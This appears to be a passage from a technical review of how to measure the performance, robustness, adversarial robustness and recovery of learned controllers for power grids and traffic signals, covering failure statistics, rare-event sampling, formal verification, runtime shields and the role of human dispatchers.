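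$$\frac{R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{default}}}{R_{\text{default}}-R_{\text{untrained}}} .$$

Suppose an untrained controller scores −300 during a disturbance and one trained with default settings scores −100, a gain of 200 points. An improvement of 34.78 percent adds that share of the gain, about 70 points, which raises the score to −30. It doesn't mean that the controller survives 34.78 percent more faults.

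The reported gains may also be somewhat overstated, because Li and colleagues selected the settings by their combined score in nominal performance, robustness and resilience, then reported gains in those same scores. Some of the settings probably scored well partly by luck. Li and colleagues also applied the selected settings to ERNIE, an existing method for training robust groups of policies, and found even larger improvements of 89.43 percent in nominal performance, 65.83 percent in robustness and 82.96 percent in resilience. This shows that the settings help with another training method, but not that they would help with new tasks or new kinds of disturbance.

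Several simple settings helped. One was saving the best version of a controller during training instead of the last, because robustness and resilience can keep changing after nominal performance levels off. This alone improved robustness by 13.62 percent on average, but nominal performance and resilience by less than 3 percent each. Another was letting the critic, a second network that estimates future rewards during training, learn faster than the policy. GAE and PopArt, two standard techniques for stabilising such estimates, reduced all three scores on average.

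The averages weight each task equally, so robots account for two-thirds of them. The advice for infrastructure is more specific but not entirely consistent. In voltage control, where an episode lasts about 200 steps, lower discount factors of 0.9 or 0.95 worked well in combination with other settings. Traffic control, where an episode lasts about 1,000 steps, benefited from a higher discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 44 steps ahead counts for only 1 percent of its value, so training gives a policy little incentive to prepare for a slow recovery. A 200-step test might not reveal this weakness.

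The paper gives two accounts of parameter sharing, in which all members of a group use one neural network. Its main text lists voltage and traffic control as cases where sharing does harm, because different places need different strategies. Its later analysis of combined settings finds that sharing helps in traffic, where the policies have similar observations and goals, but not in voltage control. The later account fits the tasks better, since Li and colleagues deliberately chose traffic tasks with similar members. Real cities have intersections of many shapes, so sharing may not help there.

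Settings mattered more than the choice of training method in 9 of the 18 tasks. On the most sensitive tasks, changing a single setting could alter nominal performance by 190 percent and robustness by more than 1,100 percent on the paper's relative scales. Two suppliers using the same method could therefore deliver very different controllers. The simultaneous gains in performance and robustness also suggest that the default controllers were far from the point where improving robustness requires giving up performance.

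### Two meanings of "resilience"

Both studies use "resilience" mainly for recovery, but they measure it differently.

| | Tjhay and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | false observations | false observations, wrong actions or a changed environment |
| During recovery | more false observations may arrive | the disturbance has ended |
| Measure | drops, lost area and time to return | total reward from the disturbed state |
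| Comparison | an undisturbed run | the scores of other controllers |

Suppose normal reward is 10 points per step, and two controllers run for 10 steps from a disturbed state. The first earns 8 points at every step, for a total of 80, but never returns to normal. The second earns nothing for three steps and 10 points in each of the remaining seven, for a total of 70. The first scores higher on Li and colleagues' formula without discounting, but the second does better on restoration time because it is back to normal after three steps.

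In this example, the lost area is 20 points for the first controller and 30 for the second, which agrees with the total reward. The two measures would contain the same information if both studies used the same starting state, period and normal level. But Tjhay and colleagues' area also includes the fall in performance, which is part of robustness, while Li and colleagues start counting after the fall.

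A controller could do well on one test and badly on the other for a more practical reason. If meters keep failing throughout a storm, a grid agent has to recover while it still receives false readings, and Li and colleagues' test would not measure whether it can. Their test is the closer match if an attack ends suddenly and leaves the grid in an unusual state.

### Noise, attacks and recovery in newer studies

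Studies from 2026 have begun to measure other combinations of properties. In *MDRC*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) exposed the same traffic-signal controllers to random noise and to attackers that could query the policy but did not know its weights. The table gives average travel times in seconds for one controller, Advanced-CoLight, at the stronger of two noise levels. One attack is designed to change the controller's choice of action as much as possible, and the other to make it choose actions with a low predicted return. The last column shows travel times for signals on a fixed timer, which use no sensors.

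| Traffic data | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Attack on choice of action | Attack on predicted return | Fixed timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan, set 1 | 329 | 497 | 495 | 521 | 428 |
| Jinan, set 3 | 332 | 490 | 479 | 406 | 383 |
| Hangzhou, set 2 | 521 | 567 | 529 | 479 | 407 |

Uniform noise caused the longest travel times in 10 of 12 comparisons across two controllers, these three data sets and both noise levels, although studies usually find that attacks do more harm than random errors. The noise stayed within the same limits as the attacks, so an ideal attacker could have done at least as much damage by copying it. The attacks targeted the next action or its predicted return, not travel time. The results therefore show that these attacks were weak, and are not evidence that the controllers had good adversarial robustness.

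In 35 of the 48 tests with noise or attacks, the fixed timer gave shorter travel times than the learned controllers. A city with badly corrupted sensors would often have been better off switching to a fixed schedule than continuing to use such a controller.

The study's remedy is a program that reconstructs the sensor readings before they reach the controller. With it, the same controllers outperformed the timer in all 48 tests. The paper calls this "state recovery", but it is mostly a form of robustness, because it restores information rather than performance and works while the disturbance continues. The experiments assume that another program has already detected the problem, so a system that had to detect it first might do worse.

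*Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026) measures whether an electricity grid becomes stable again after a fault and how long this takes. The learned controller stabilised the grid in all 24 trials, which included three faults absent from its training. A central controller with information about the whole system also succeeded every time, but it took 43.24 seconds on average, compared with 11.95 for the learned controller. A test that recorded only success would have missed this difference. The learned controller's times of about 7 to 12 seconds on the unfamiliar faults are encouraging, but 24 trials are not many. A controller that fails one trial in nine on average would still have about a 6 percent chance of passing 24 independent trials.

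Robotics provides a more direct comparison of robustness and recovery. *RoboRecover* (2026) tests whether robots can continue a task after their own actions have gone wrong. An earlier study tested four of the same policies for robustness to preset changes, such as different lighting or camera positions. The least robust of the four, at 51.5 percent, had the second-highest recovery rate, at 54 percent. Four policies are too few to estimate a correlation, and recovering after a robot knocks over an object is a different problem from recovering after a power line overloads. But the result agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that a controller can have one property without the other.

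None of these newer studies measures nominal performance, accidental disturbances, attacks and recovery on the same infrastructure controller. AI4REALNET, the European project behind Tjhay and colleagues' work, has since developed a broader set of tests. Its evaluation plan has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service. The plan uses perturbation agents designed for each field to simulate failures and cyberattacks, and also assesses how well people work with the AI system.

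## How to measure the properties together

An operator can measure nominal performance, robustness, adversarial robustness and recovery in one set of simulations if every controller faces the same scenarios. Most of the steps come from published test designs. The harder questions are how to count failed runs, how many runs are enough, and how to compare controllers that do well on different measures.

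### Choosing what to measure

Engineers should use the service level as the main measure instead of the training reward, which can rise while customers receive less power. They should still record the reward because it helps explain a policy's behaviour.

The test also needs safety limits, since a controller might supply every customer by overloading equipment. Typically, no line may exceed 100 percent of its thermal limit, and every voltage must stay within 5 percent of normal. Garcés and colleagues also record how much room remains before a limit is reached. A controller that keeps a line at 99 percent of its limit leaves less room for the next disturbance than one that keeps it at 85 percent. They also record the longest time a controller takes to make a decision. A policy that usually takes a millisecond but occasionally takes ten minutes would sometimes miss the deadline in a five-minute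 control cycle.

Engineers then list the disturbances. A list for a grid policy might look like this.

| Disturbance | Source | Size | Duration | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed meter | measurements | one reading drops to zero | 30 minutes on average | from maintenance records |
| Line outage | grid | any one line | until repair | from outage records |
| Line outage and failed meter | both | one line and its own meter | until repair | a rough range, from few cases |
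| High demand | grid | 10 percent above forecast | one day | from past forecast errors |
| False data | attacker | up to 10 percent of every reading | whole run | unknown |

The figures for meters and false data follow Tjhay and colleagues, whose random faults last six five-minute steps on average. They limit false data to 10 percent because earlier work found that a control room's usual checks cannot detect changes of up to that size.

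The frequency of an attack is unknown, so the list needs an attack budget instead. The budget is a threat model that also limits how often the attacker can act and how much computing time it can use to prepare. The limit on computing time matters, since a policy may survive a learned attacker only because the attacker had too little training.

### Running every controller on the same scenarios

Each controller runs through each scenario with and without the disturbance, using the same weather, demand and random seed (the number that fixes a simulator's random draws). This removes much of the chance variation from the comparison. Suppose the scores of two controllers each have a standard deviation of 20 points, mainly because some weeks are harder than others, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.9 when the weeks are the same. With different weeks, the difference between the scores has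 a standard deviation of 28 points. With the same weeks, it is

$$\sqrt{20^2+20^2-2(0.9)(20)(20)}\approx 8.9 .$$

The paired test needs about a tenth as many runs for the same precision. But a shared seed works only if the simulator draws weather and faults separately from any random choices the policy makes. Otherwise, the first difference between two policies' actions can shift all the later draws, so the runs no longer have the same weather.

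Attacks are an exception. Every policy should face the same attack budget, but engineers should train a new attacker against each one. An attack designed for one policy may miss another's weaknesses and make that second policy look more robust than it is.

The comparison should also include a simple rule-based controller and a run with no control actions. In the traffic-signal experiments, for example, including a fixed timer made it easier to see that learned control with noisy sensors often performed worse than a timer that used no sensors. If the policy will operate with a filter and a fallback, engineers should test it both alone and with them.

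The table gives invented results for two learned policies, E and F. The first four rows show the average percentage of demand supplied, with supply counted as zero after a blackout. The worst disturbance is a line outage combined with a failed meter.

| Result | Policy E | Policy F | Simple rules | No action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 98 | 92 | 90 | 70 |
| Accidents, weighted by frequency | 96 | 89 | 87 | 60 |
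| Worst disturbance in the set | 40 | 80 | 78 | 20 |
| Attack within the budget | 75 | 72 | 80 | 70 |
| Runs survived, worst disturbance | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average recovery time, worst disturbance | 184 steps | 57 steps | 84 steps | 260 steps |

Policy E retains 41 percent of its normal performance in the worst disturbance, and F retains 87 percent. A report should give both this share and the amount of power supplied, because the share alone can mislead. A policy of taking no action retains 100 percent under false data because it never uses the readings, yet it supplies less power than any of the controllers. Under attack, F retains a slightly larger share than E but supplies less power.

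### Counting the runs that never recover

The recovery times in the table depend on how engineers treat failed runs. Under the worst disturbance, policy E failed permanently in six of its ten runs and took 10 steps to recover in the other four. Policy F failed permanently in one of its ten runs and took 30 steps to recover in the other nine. An average over only the runs that recovered makes E look three times as fast as F, but it leaves out E's six failures.

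If a permanent failure counts as 300 steps, the length of the test, the averages are

$$\frac{6(300)+4(10)}{10}=184 \quad\text{for E},\qquad \frac{1(300)+9(30)}{10}=57 \quad\text{for F}.$$

The result depends on the 300-step limit. With a limit below 46 steps, E would again have the lower average because its successful recoveries are quick. Engineers should therefore set the limit before they see the results and base it on the needs of the service, such as how long a hospital's backup power lasts.

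Statisticians call a recovery time censored if they know only that it is longer than the time observed. For example, a run may reach its scheduled end while the controller is still restoring supply. Survival curves, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can include such runs. Here, the curve shows the share of runs that have not yet recovered. If $d_i$ runs recover at time $t_i$, out of $n_i$ that were still running and unrecovered just before it, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of that share is

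$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\Big(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\Big).$$

Suppose three of four runs recover, at steps 10, 30 and 40, and the test stops the fourth at step 20, before it recovers. The curve drops to 3/4 at step 10. At step 30, one of the two remaining runs recovers, so the curve drops to 3/8, and at step 40 it reaches zero. The stopped run counts for as long as engineers observed it, so they don't have to guess when it would have recovered.

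This method assumes that the reason a run stopped is unrelated to when it would have recovered. That holds for runs that reach their scheduled end, but not for those that end in a blackout. If E's six blackouts happened at step 5 and engineers treated them as censored, only four runs would remain at step 10. All four recover at that step, so the curve would fall to zero and suggest that E always recovers within 10 steps. Engineers should instead count a permanent failure as unrecovered until the end of the test.

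Treated this way, E's curve falls to 60 percent at step 10 and stays there, while F's falls to 10 percent at step 30. The areas under the curves up to step 300 are 184 and 57 steps, the same as the averages above. The curves also show that E is ahead for the first 30 steps, which can't be seen from the averages.

Published recovery times can be hard to interpret for this reason. Tjhay and colleagues measure restoration time from the lowest reward to the highest reward after it, so a run can have a restoration time even if its reward never returns to normal. They also do not state how they handled episodes that ended in grid failure when computing the averages.

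### How many runs are enough

Ten runs are too few to be sure that F survives more often than E. With 95 percent confidence, E's true survival rate is between about 12 and 74 percent and F's is between about 55 and 100 percent, so the ranges overlap.

A test without any failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a controller fails with probability $p$ in each independent run, its chance of passing $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

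$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Tjhay and colleagues used 35 episodes. If a controller survived all 35, its true failure rate could still be about 8 percent. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 runs without a failure. If each run is a four-week episode, that is about 2,300 years of operation. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 runs. This figure comes from the binomial calculation that *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses as its baseline.

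Estimating a low failure rate takes even more runs than showing that it is below a limit. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) considers a robot policy that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs, or once every 2,800 runs on average. Estimating that rate with a typical error of about 10 percent requires about 100 failures, which would take about 280,000 runs.

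The runs must also be independent. A thousand runs that reuse the same five weeks of weather are little evidence of how a controller would perform in a sixth. A thousand runs of one trained policy also cannot show how reliable the training method is, because training again might produce a much worse policy. Li and colleagues therefore trained every version five times, and their study took about 230,000 GPU hours.

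### Sampling rare failures

Engineers can reduce the number of runs by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. In importance sampling, each run gets a weight $w_i$, its probability in reality divided by its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i f_i ,$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose a combined fault makes up 1 percent of real disturbances but half of a 1,000-run test. Each run with that fault has a weight of 0.02. If the policy fails in 40 of those 500 runs and never in the others, its estimated failure rate is $40\times0.02/1000$, or 0.08 percent. An ordinary test of 1,000 runs would include the combined fault only about ten times and would probably find one failure or none.

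Importance sampling can be much more precise than plain sampling. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) tested a version of it on four simulated systems, including an aircraft collision-avoidance system, that failed 2 to 7 times in 100,000 runs. With 50,000 runs per estimate, plain sampling was off by 28 to 81 percent on average, and the paper's method by 6 to 18 percent.

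The main danger is missing a type of failure. One of the four systems balanced a pendulum that could fall to the left or the right. An older method learned to push it only one way, so it found only one type of fall and underestimated the failure rate by about half. A grid test that concentrates on overloads could miss voltage failures in the same way, and its estimate would look precise even though it was too low.

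Dietrich and colleagues reduce this danger by mixing dangerous conditions with ordinary ones. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the runs comes from the dangerous group, no weight exceeds $1/(1-\alpha)$, so they can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate with a chosen confidence. The benefit depends on how well engineers can locate the failures beforehand. In a simplified car-following problem, the limit approached the true rate much faster than with plain sampling. For a simulated drone, where the failures were harder to locate, a million runs gave a limit of 1.38 percent, compared with 1.43 percent from plain sampling.

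Subset simulation approaches a rare failure in stages. Liu, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events*, used it to estimate how often a nine-node grid becomes unstable after a short circuit. They simulated 1,000 random combinations of wind and demand, kept the 100 closest to instability, and generated 900 new combinations similar to those. After they had done this three times, an average of 489 of the last 1,000 cases were unstable. Each stage kept the most dangerous tenth, so the estimated probability is

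$$0.1^3\times 0.489 \approx 0.0005 .$$

This took about 3,700 simulations. Plain sampling with the same number found 1.6 unstable cases on average, and found none in 22 of 100 attempts. However, the 489 cases are variations on one another, so they contain less information than 489 independent failures. The spread of the estimates suggests that plain sampling would need about 19,000 simulations for the same precision, about five times as many. The unstable cases also helped to identify unusually low demand at one node as a cause.

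Another method replaces sampling with a search for the most likely failure. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) finds the most probable combination of changes in demand and generation that causes collapse. If that combination is $\beta$ standard deviations from normal conditions, a first estimate of the collapse probability is $\Phi(-\beta)$, the area in the tail of a bell curve. At four standard deviations, it is about 3 in 100,000. The method needs equations for the boundary between stable and unstable conditions, which are hard to write for a learned policy. A switching policy may also have several separate groups of failures, so the most likely one may account for only part of the risk.

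### What formal verification can certify

A mathematical proof can rule out a failure within the limits of its model, which no number of test runs can do. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates proofs about one decision from proofs about a whole run.

A proof about one decision covers every input in a chosen range. For example, it might show that meter errors of up to 2 percent in a particular grid state cannot make the policy open a certain breaker. The tools for these proofs are the most mature and need no model of the grid, although computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the neural network. But a policy can pass this test at every step and still break a safety limit later, because small errors can add up.

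A proof about a whole run has to include a model of how the equipment responds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to produce such a proof with a widely used verification program. The program calculates guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a quantity over a range of states. If the bounds are too loose to decide whether the property holds, it splits the range into smaller ones and recalculates. The result is "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

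Such a program can certify recovery as well as safety. Suppose $g(x)$ is the state one step after $x$ when the policy is in control, and $V$ is a function that equals zero at the target state and is positive everywhere else. If the program proves that

$$V(g(x))<V(x)$$

for every other state in a region around the target, then $V$ falls at every step and the system returns to the target from any state close enough to it. Control engineers call $V$ a Lyapunov function. A recovery test with 1,000 starting states covers only those 1,000, whereas this proof covers all the states in between.

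Researchers have applied verification to single decisions in fairly large power grids. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to predict economical operating points for grids of 57 to 793 nodes. They then calculated how far the predictions could exceed operating limits for any demand within a set range. Including the worst case in training reduced the largest violations substantially but did not eliminate them. They left for later work the limits that link one time step to the next, such as how fast a generator can change its output.

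Proofs over many steps exist mainly for smaller problems. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) covers cruise control, a docking manoeuvre and a simulated car. The controllers divide the possible states into cells and use one action in each. A program calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach. If that set never includes an unsafe state, the controller is safe for the period covered, or indefinitely if the set stops growing.

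When a controller fails this check, the program works backwards to find an earlier action to change, since a car may already be going too fast to stop when the danger appears. It then changes the controller only in the affected cells. Retraining could also fix the problem but might introduce new failures elsewhere. Kresse and colleagues repaired controllers in all three problems.

A safe controller can fail verification, because the calculated set usually includes some states that the real system cannot reach. This overestimate tends to grow with the length of the run. Marzari and colleagues also describe policies with memory, groups of policies and rare events over long periods as open problems. None of these studies certifies a learned switching policy on a transmission grid for a whole day, so an operator in 2026 would still depend mostly on simulation to check one over that period.

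Verification can make the simulations more efficient by finding where a policy makes unsafe decisions. Engineers could then run more tests in and around those regions. On one aircraft collision-avoidance problem in the survey, mapping the unsafe inputs exactly took 6,352 seconds, while approximate methods found about 90 percent of them in 13 seconds or less.

### Errors in the simulator

Every result above assumes that the simulator is right. Dietrich and colleagues give a simple example with a car that must brake behind another. They started with conditions from which the car could always stop in time if it braked at 8 metres per second squared. When they reduced the braking to 3, the car crashed in about 0.8 percent of those conditions. The original guarantee was mathematically correct, but it assumed the stronger braking.

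A grid simulator may also leave out failures that matter. *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (2026) attributes the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal mainly to voltage stability problems, not to a cascade of overloaded lines. A test that scored policies only on line overloads would have missed that danger. *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies* (2025) contrasts ordinary power-flow calculations with equations for how generators and loads respond over time. A switching action can leave every line within its limit in a power-flow calculation and still make generators lose synchronism within seconds.

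More runs do not reduce this error. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and reality give to any event. Then

$$p_{\text{real}}\le p_{\text{sim}}+\delta .$$

If 30,000 runs without a failure show that the simulated failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, but the gap $\delta$ between the simulated and real rates could be 1 in 1,000, the real rate could be as high as 11 in 10,000. Nobody can measure $\delta$ precisely for rare events, because that would require a long record of real failures.

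Engineers can still check whether their conclusions depend on the simulator. They can repeat the test with different equipment settings or a second simulator, and report whether the ranking of the controllers changes. They can also compare the simulator's output with recordings of past faults. Running a controller in a real control room without letting it act would show whether it gives sensible advice on real data, but not how its actions would have affected the grid.

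### Combining the results

The simplest way to combine the results is a weighted score. Suppose an operator gives weights of 50, 30, 10 and 10 percent to the first four rows of the invented table. Policy E scores 89.3, F scores 87.9 and the simple rules score 86.9. E ranks first even though it fails permanently in six of ten runs with the worst disturbance. If it supplied no power during that disturbance, its score would fall only to 85.3.

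A weighted score can hide a rare collapse because good results elsewhere offset it. The worst disturbance has a weight of 10 percent, so it can never lower a controller's score by more than 10 points. It counts for even less in the accident average because it is rare. If the operator moved 10 percentage points of weight from normal conditions to the worst disturbance, F would have the higher score, 86.7 to 83.5, and few operators could defend one set of weights over the other.

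Minimum thresholds prevent this compensation. An operator might require at least 90 percent of demand in normal conditions, 85 percent under accidents, 75 percent in the worst disturbance and 70 percent under attack, with an average recovery time below 100 steps. Policy E fails two of these requirements, while F and the simple rules meet them all. But thresholds treat a narrow miss like a complete failure. They also give a supplier no reason to exceed them, so the operator still needs a way to choose among the controllers that pass.

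A Pareto comparison eliminates a controller only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. It needs no weights, but it often eliminates few options. In the table, it eliminates only the option of taking no action. E is best in normal conditions, F in the worst disturbance, and the simple rules under attack. Elimination becomes rarer as measures are added. If two controllers' results are unrelated across measures, the chance that one beats the other on all of them is 50 percent with two measures but only about 3 percent with six.

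A sensible way to combine these methods is to apply the thresholds first, make a Pareto comparison of the controllers that pass, and then let the operator choose among those that remain. Here the operator would choose between F, which supplies more power in normal conditions, and the simple rules, which do better under attack and are easier to understand.

The thresholds should apply to what the evidence can support rather than to the average result. Policy F survived nine of ten runs, but ten runs are too few to establish that its true survival rate is above 80 percent. Fourteen runs without a failure would be enough. An operator who doubts the simulator can add a further margin.

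AESIA expects a provider to document its robustness metrics and thresholds, and gives the organisation using the system its own duties. The provider should not choose the thresholds alone, because it benefits from low ones and may not know how long the local hospital can manage without power. The grid operator is better placed to set them, together with the regulator where a failure would affect the public. They should set the thresholds before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it is tempting to put a threshold just below a favoured controller's score. Tjhay and colleagues leave to future work how to agree on thresholds with decision-makers.

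## Which properties matter to an operator

Few controllers will score best on every measure, so an operator who sets thresholds also has to decide which ones should be strictest, and that depends on the controller's job. The same network could propose switching actions to a dispatcher or carry them out itself every five minutes, while a smaller one could run inside an inverter and react in milliseconds. For each job, the operator needs to know whether staff can undo a bad action, how fast the fallback acts, and who can access the controller's inputs.

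Let $t_{\text{harm}}$ be the time between a bad action and damage that nobody can quickly reverse, such as a blackout. The fallback can prevent the damage only if

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{act}}<t_{\text{harm}} .$$

Suppose protective equipment disconnects an overloaded line after 15 minutes. If staff notice the controller's bad action in 5 minutes, take 7 to choose a remedy and 1 to switch, they finish with 2 minutes to spare. If they need 10 minutes to notice it, the line trips first. Recovery can make up for a policy's lack of robustness only if staff can finish before the line trips; otherwise, the policy has to withstand the disturbance by itself.

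| Role | Can staff undo a bad action? | Fallback | Who can reach the inputs | Put first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | yes, by rejecting it | dispatcher, already at work | anyone who can alter control-room data | accuracy |
| Closed loop, minutes to spare | often, if they act in time | simpler controller or dispatcher, within minutes | the same people | recovery if handover is fast enough, otherwise robustness |
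| Faster than people | rarely | automatic protection | mainly people with access to the device | robustness |

### An adviser whose proposals a dispatcher checks

The case for prioritizing accuracy is strongest when the controller only advises a dispatcher, who can discard a bad proposal before it affects the grid. Most of an adviser's value comes from ordinary days. One percent of Germany's congestion costs for 2024 is about 28 million euros, so a small improvement in routine advice could pay for itself quickly. ERCOT, the company that runs most of the Texas grid, says in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that it expects learned decision support to help its staff make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments.

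Accuracy also affects whether dispatchers keep heeding an adviser's alerts. Suppose an adviser checks the grid in all 2,016 five-minute cycles of a week, and 20 of them need action. It flags 19 of the 20, but also 2 percent of the quiet cycles, or about 40, so only about a third of its alerts are genuine. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.2 percent would raise that share to 83 percent, whereas catching the twentieth real case would hardly change it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners from six other countries, tells operators to make this comparison between false alarms and real events. It warns that false alarms distract staff and can lead to further mistakes. (Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.)

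This argument assumes that the dispatcher checks proposals carefully. Suppose 4 percent of an adviser's proposals are harmful and the dispatcher misses a tenth of those, so 0.4 percent of all proposals do damage. With a better adviser, only 1 percent of proposals are harmful, but the dispatcher comes to trust it and misses half of those, so 0.5 percent do damage. An operator should therefore measure both how many errors the adviser makes and how many planted errors dispatchers catch.

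The check also has to be independent. If the dispatcher runs a power-flow calculation on the same false readings the policy used, a bad action the policy proposes will pass the check.

### A closed-loop controller with minutes to spare

When a policy acts without approval, the time available to correct a failure matters most. Suppose a server room takes 20 minutes to overheat after its cooling controller fails, and a thermostat can take over within one minute. The operator can accept a policy that fails fairly often if each failure does little harm. Recovery should be the priority in this case, and money is better spent on detecting failures than on making them rarer.

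On a transmission grid, the same reasoning often leads the operator to prioritize robustness. A bad switching action can overload several lines at once, and after the first line disconnects, there is less time before the next one does. If the operator cannot show that a handover can be completed in the time available, the policy has to withstand the likely faults without help.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, would keep a person involved in decisions about such tasks. They distinguish supervision, where a person can interrupt an automated system, from approval, where the system cannot act until a person agrees. They consider supervision suitable for steady operation and predictive maintenance, but want approval for reconfiguring a network or restoring service. In a crisis, they would also have people set the goals and limits. A distracted dispatcher lets a bad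 action through under supervision but holds up a good one under approval, so approval could make things worse on a grid where delay is the greater danger.

The general argument for putting recovery first is that no disturbance set is complete. CISA and its partners tell operators that they cannot reduce risk to zero and that incidents are inevitable. This is a good reason for every operator to have a recovery plan, but a weaker reason to accept a fragile policy, because some jobs do not allow time for recovery.

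### A controller that acts faster than people

In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grids, issued its most serious type of alert. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that the alert followed events in which demand from data centres and similar users fell by more than 1,000 megawatts within seconds. That is comparable to losing a large power station, except that the grid has too much power instead of too little. NERC says such events can unfold faster than conventional operators can respond.

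Sharma and Pursiainen accept automation without routine human involvement for balancing power within milliseconds and stopping cascades, if engineers have assured safety through the design. CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, which, taken literally, would rule out learned control in the one role where humans are too slow to help. Relays and conventional controllers already do much of this fast work, and CISA also tells operators to consider established technology before choosing AI. A learned policy should have to show a clear advantage over this existing equipment.

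If an operator does use a learned controller, robustness should come first, because nobody can correct a mistake in time. Engineers can also limit how much the policy can change. For example, if a conventional controller sets an inverter's output and the policy may adjust it by at most 5 percent, even a completely wrong policy can't move the output further than that, though the limit also caps the benefit. According to CISA, some modern industrial controllers already run small pre-trained models for tasks such as load balancing. However, a model that is too slow for its control loop is unsuitable no matter how accurate it is.

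### When attacks should come first

An operator's exposure to attack depends more on access than on speed. A controller that reads a sensor in its own locked cabinet is harder to feed false data than an advisory system whose data cross a company network. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, argues that the threat is already present because state-backed groups are mapping the control loops of physical equipment. Lee has a commercial interest in this argument, since he runs Dragos, which sells industrial cybersecurity. Even so, an attacker who understands a control loop is the kind who could exploit a learned policy's weaknesses.

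Restricting access to the control network is often a better first step than adversarial training. An intruder who can open breakers directly doesn't need to deceive the policy. Restricting access protects the policy, the dispatcher's tools and the fallback, while adversarial training protects only the policy. CISA recommends sending data out of the control network without giving the AI system permanent access to that network. This works well for a system that only gives advice, but a closed-loop controller outside the network needs a return path for its commands, which an attacker could also use.

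Adversarial robustness should come first when outsiders can plausibly alter the inputs and the fallback depends on the same data, because the operator then has no independent way to notice an attack.

### What a runtime shield adds

A runtime shield changes these priorities because it can replace some bad actions before they reach the equipment. Malik's shield simulates each proposed action one step ahead. Malik also tested it on the 14-node grid after forcing a line out of service. The table gives averages over 20 episodes, each lasting at most 200 steps (just under 17 hours).

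| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Actions blocked per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

In the two-level policy, the upper level chooses either to do nothing or to disconnect a single line, and the lower level then checks whether that action is feasible.

Adding the shield to the ordinary policy tripled its survival time, which is good evidence that a shield can help a fragile policy. But the average peak loading was still 14 percent above the limit, so the shield did not guarantee safety. One likely reason is that an outage can overload a line before the policy acts, and sometimes no action on the list will relieve the overload.

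The evidence for the two-level design is weaker. Its shield blocked only one action every four episodes, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the shield. Malik did not report how the two-level policy performed without a shield after an outage, or how long the grid would have survived with no action at all. On a larger grid without forced outages, the ordinary policy also survived all 200 steps with no shield. Its peak loading was 88 percent, compared with 87 percent for the full system. That test was probably too easy, since the standard algorithm that Marchesini and colleagues tested lasted a day or two on grids of similar size.

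The paper also describes its shield inconsistently. In the main text, the shield looks for the safe action closest to the proposed one, but in the appendix it blocks any action that would load a line above 98 percent and does nothing instead. The difference matters after an outage, when doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice. The text also still contains an instruction to insert the figures, so the results need to be independently replicated before an operator relies on them.

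A shield of this kind cannot catch some failures, because its simulation relies on the same readings as the policy. Engineers can add a margin for errors of known size. If readings may be wrong by 5 percentage points and the simulator by another 3, the shield has to block every action with a predicted loading above 92 percent. The margin makes the controller more cautious and does not help if a meter fails completely or the simulator has the wrong network layout. CISA suggests validating outputs with other sensors, such as temperature or voltage sensors, which can reveal such errors if they do not share the same fault.

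A shield that looks one step ahead can also approve a series of actions that are individually safe but leave the grid with no safe action when demand peaks in the evening. Malik proposes longer simulations as future work. A shield that only blocks actions cannot help when the policy should act but does not. Sharma and Pursiainen count both omissions and wrong actions among the main dangers of AI in infrastructure.

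### Detecting trouble and handing over

The fallback needs a signal that conditions have moved outside the range in which engineers tested the policy. The simplest check compares each reading with the lowest and highest values in the tests. It misses unfamiliar combinations of ordinary values, such as low current on a line that should be busy given the readings on neighbouring lines. A second check compares the simulator's predicted loading with the metered loading five minutes later. A large difference could mean a failed meter, a wrong model or an attack, any of which gives the operator reason to distrust the policy. The policy's own confidence is a poor substitute for these checks, because it may be high when the policy is wrong.

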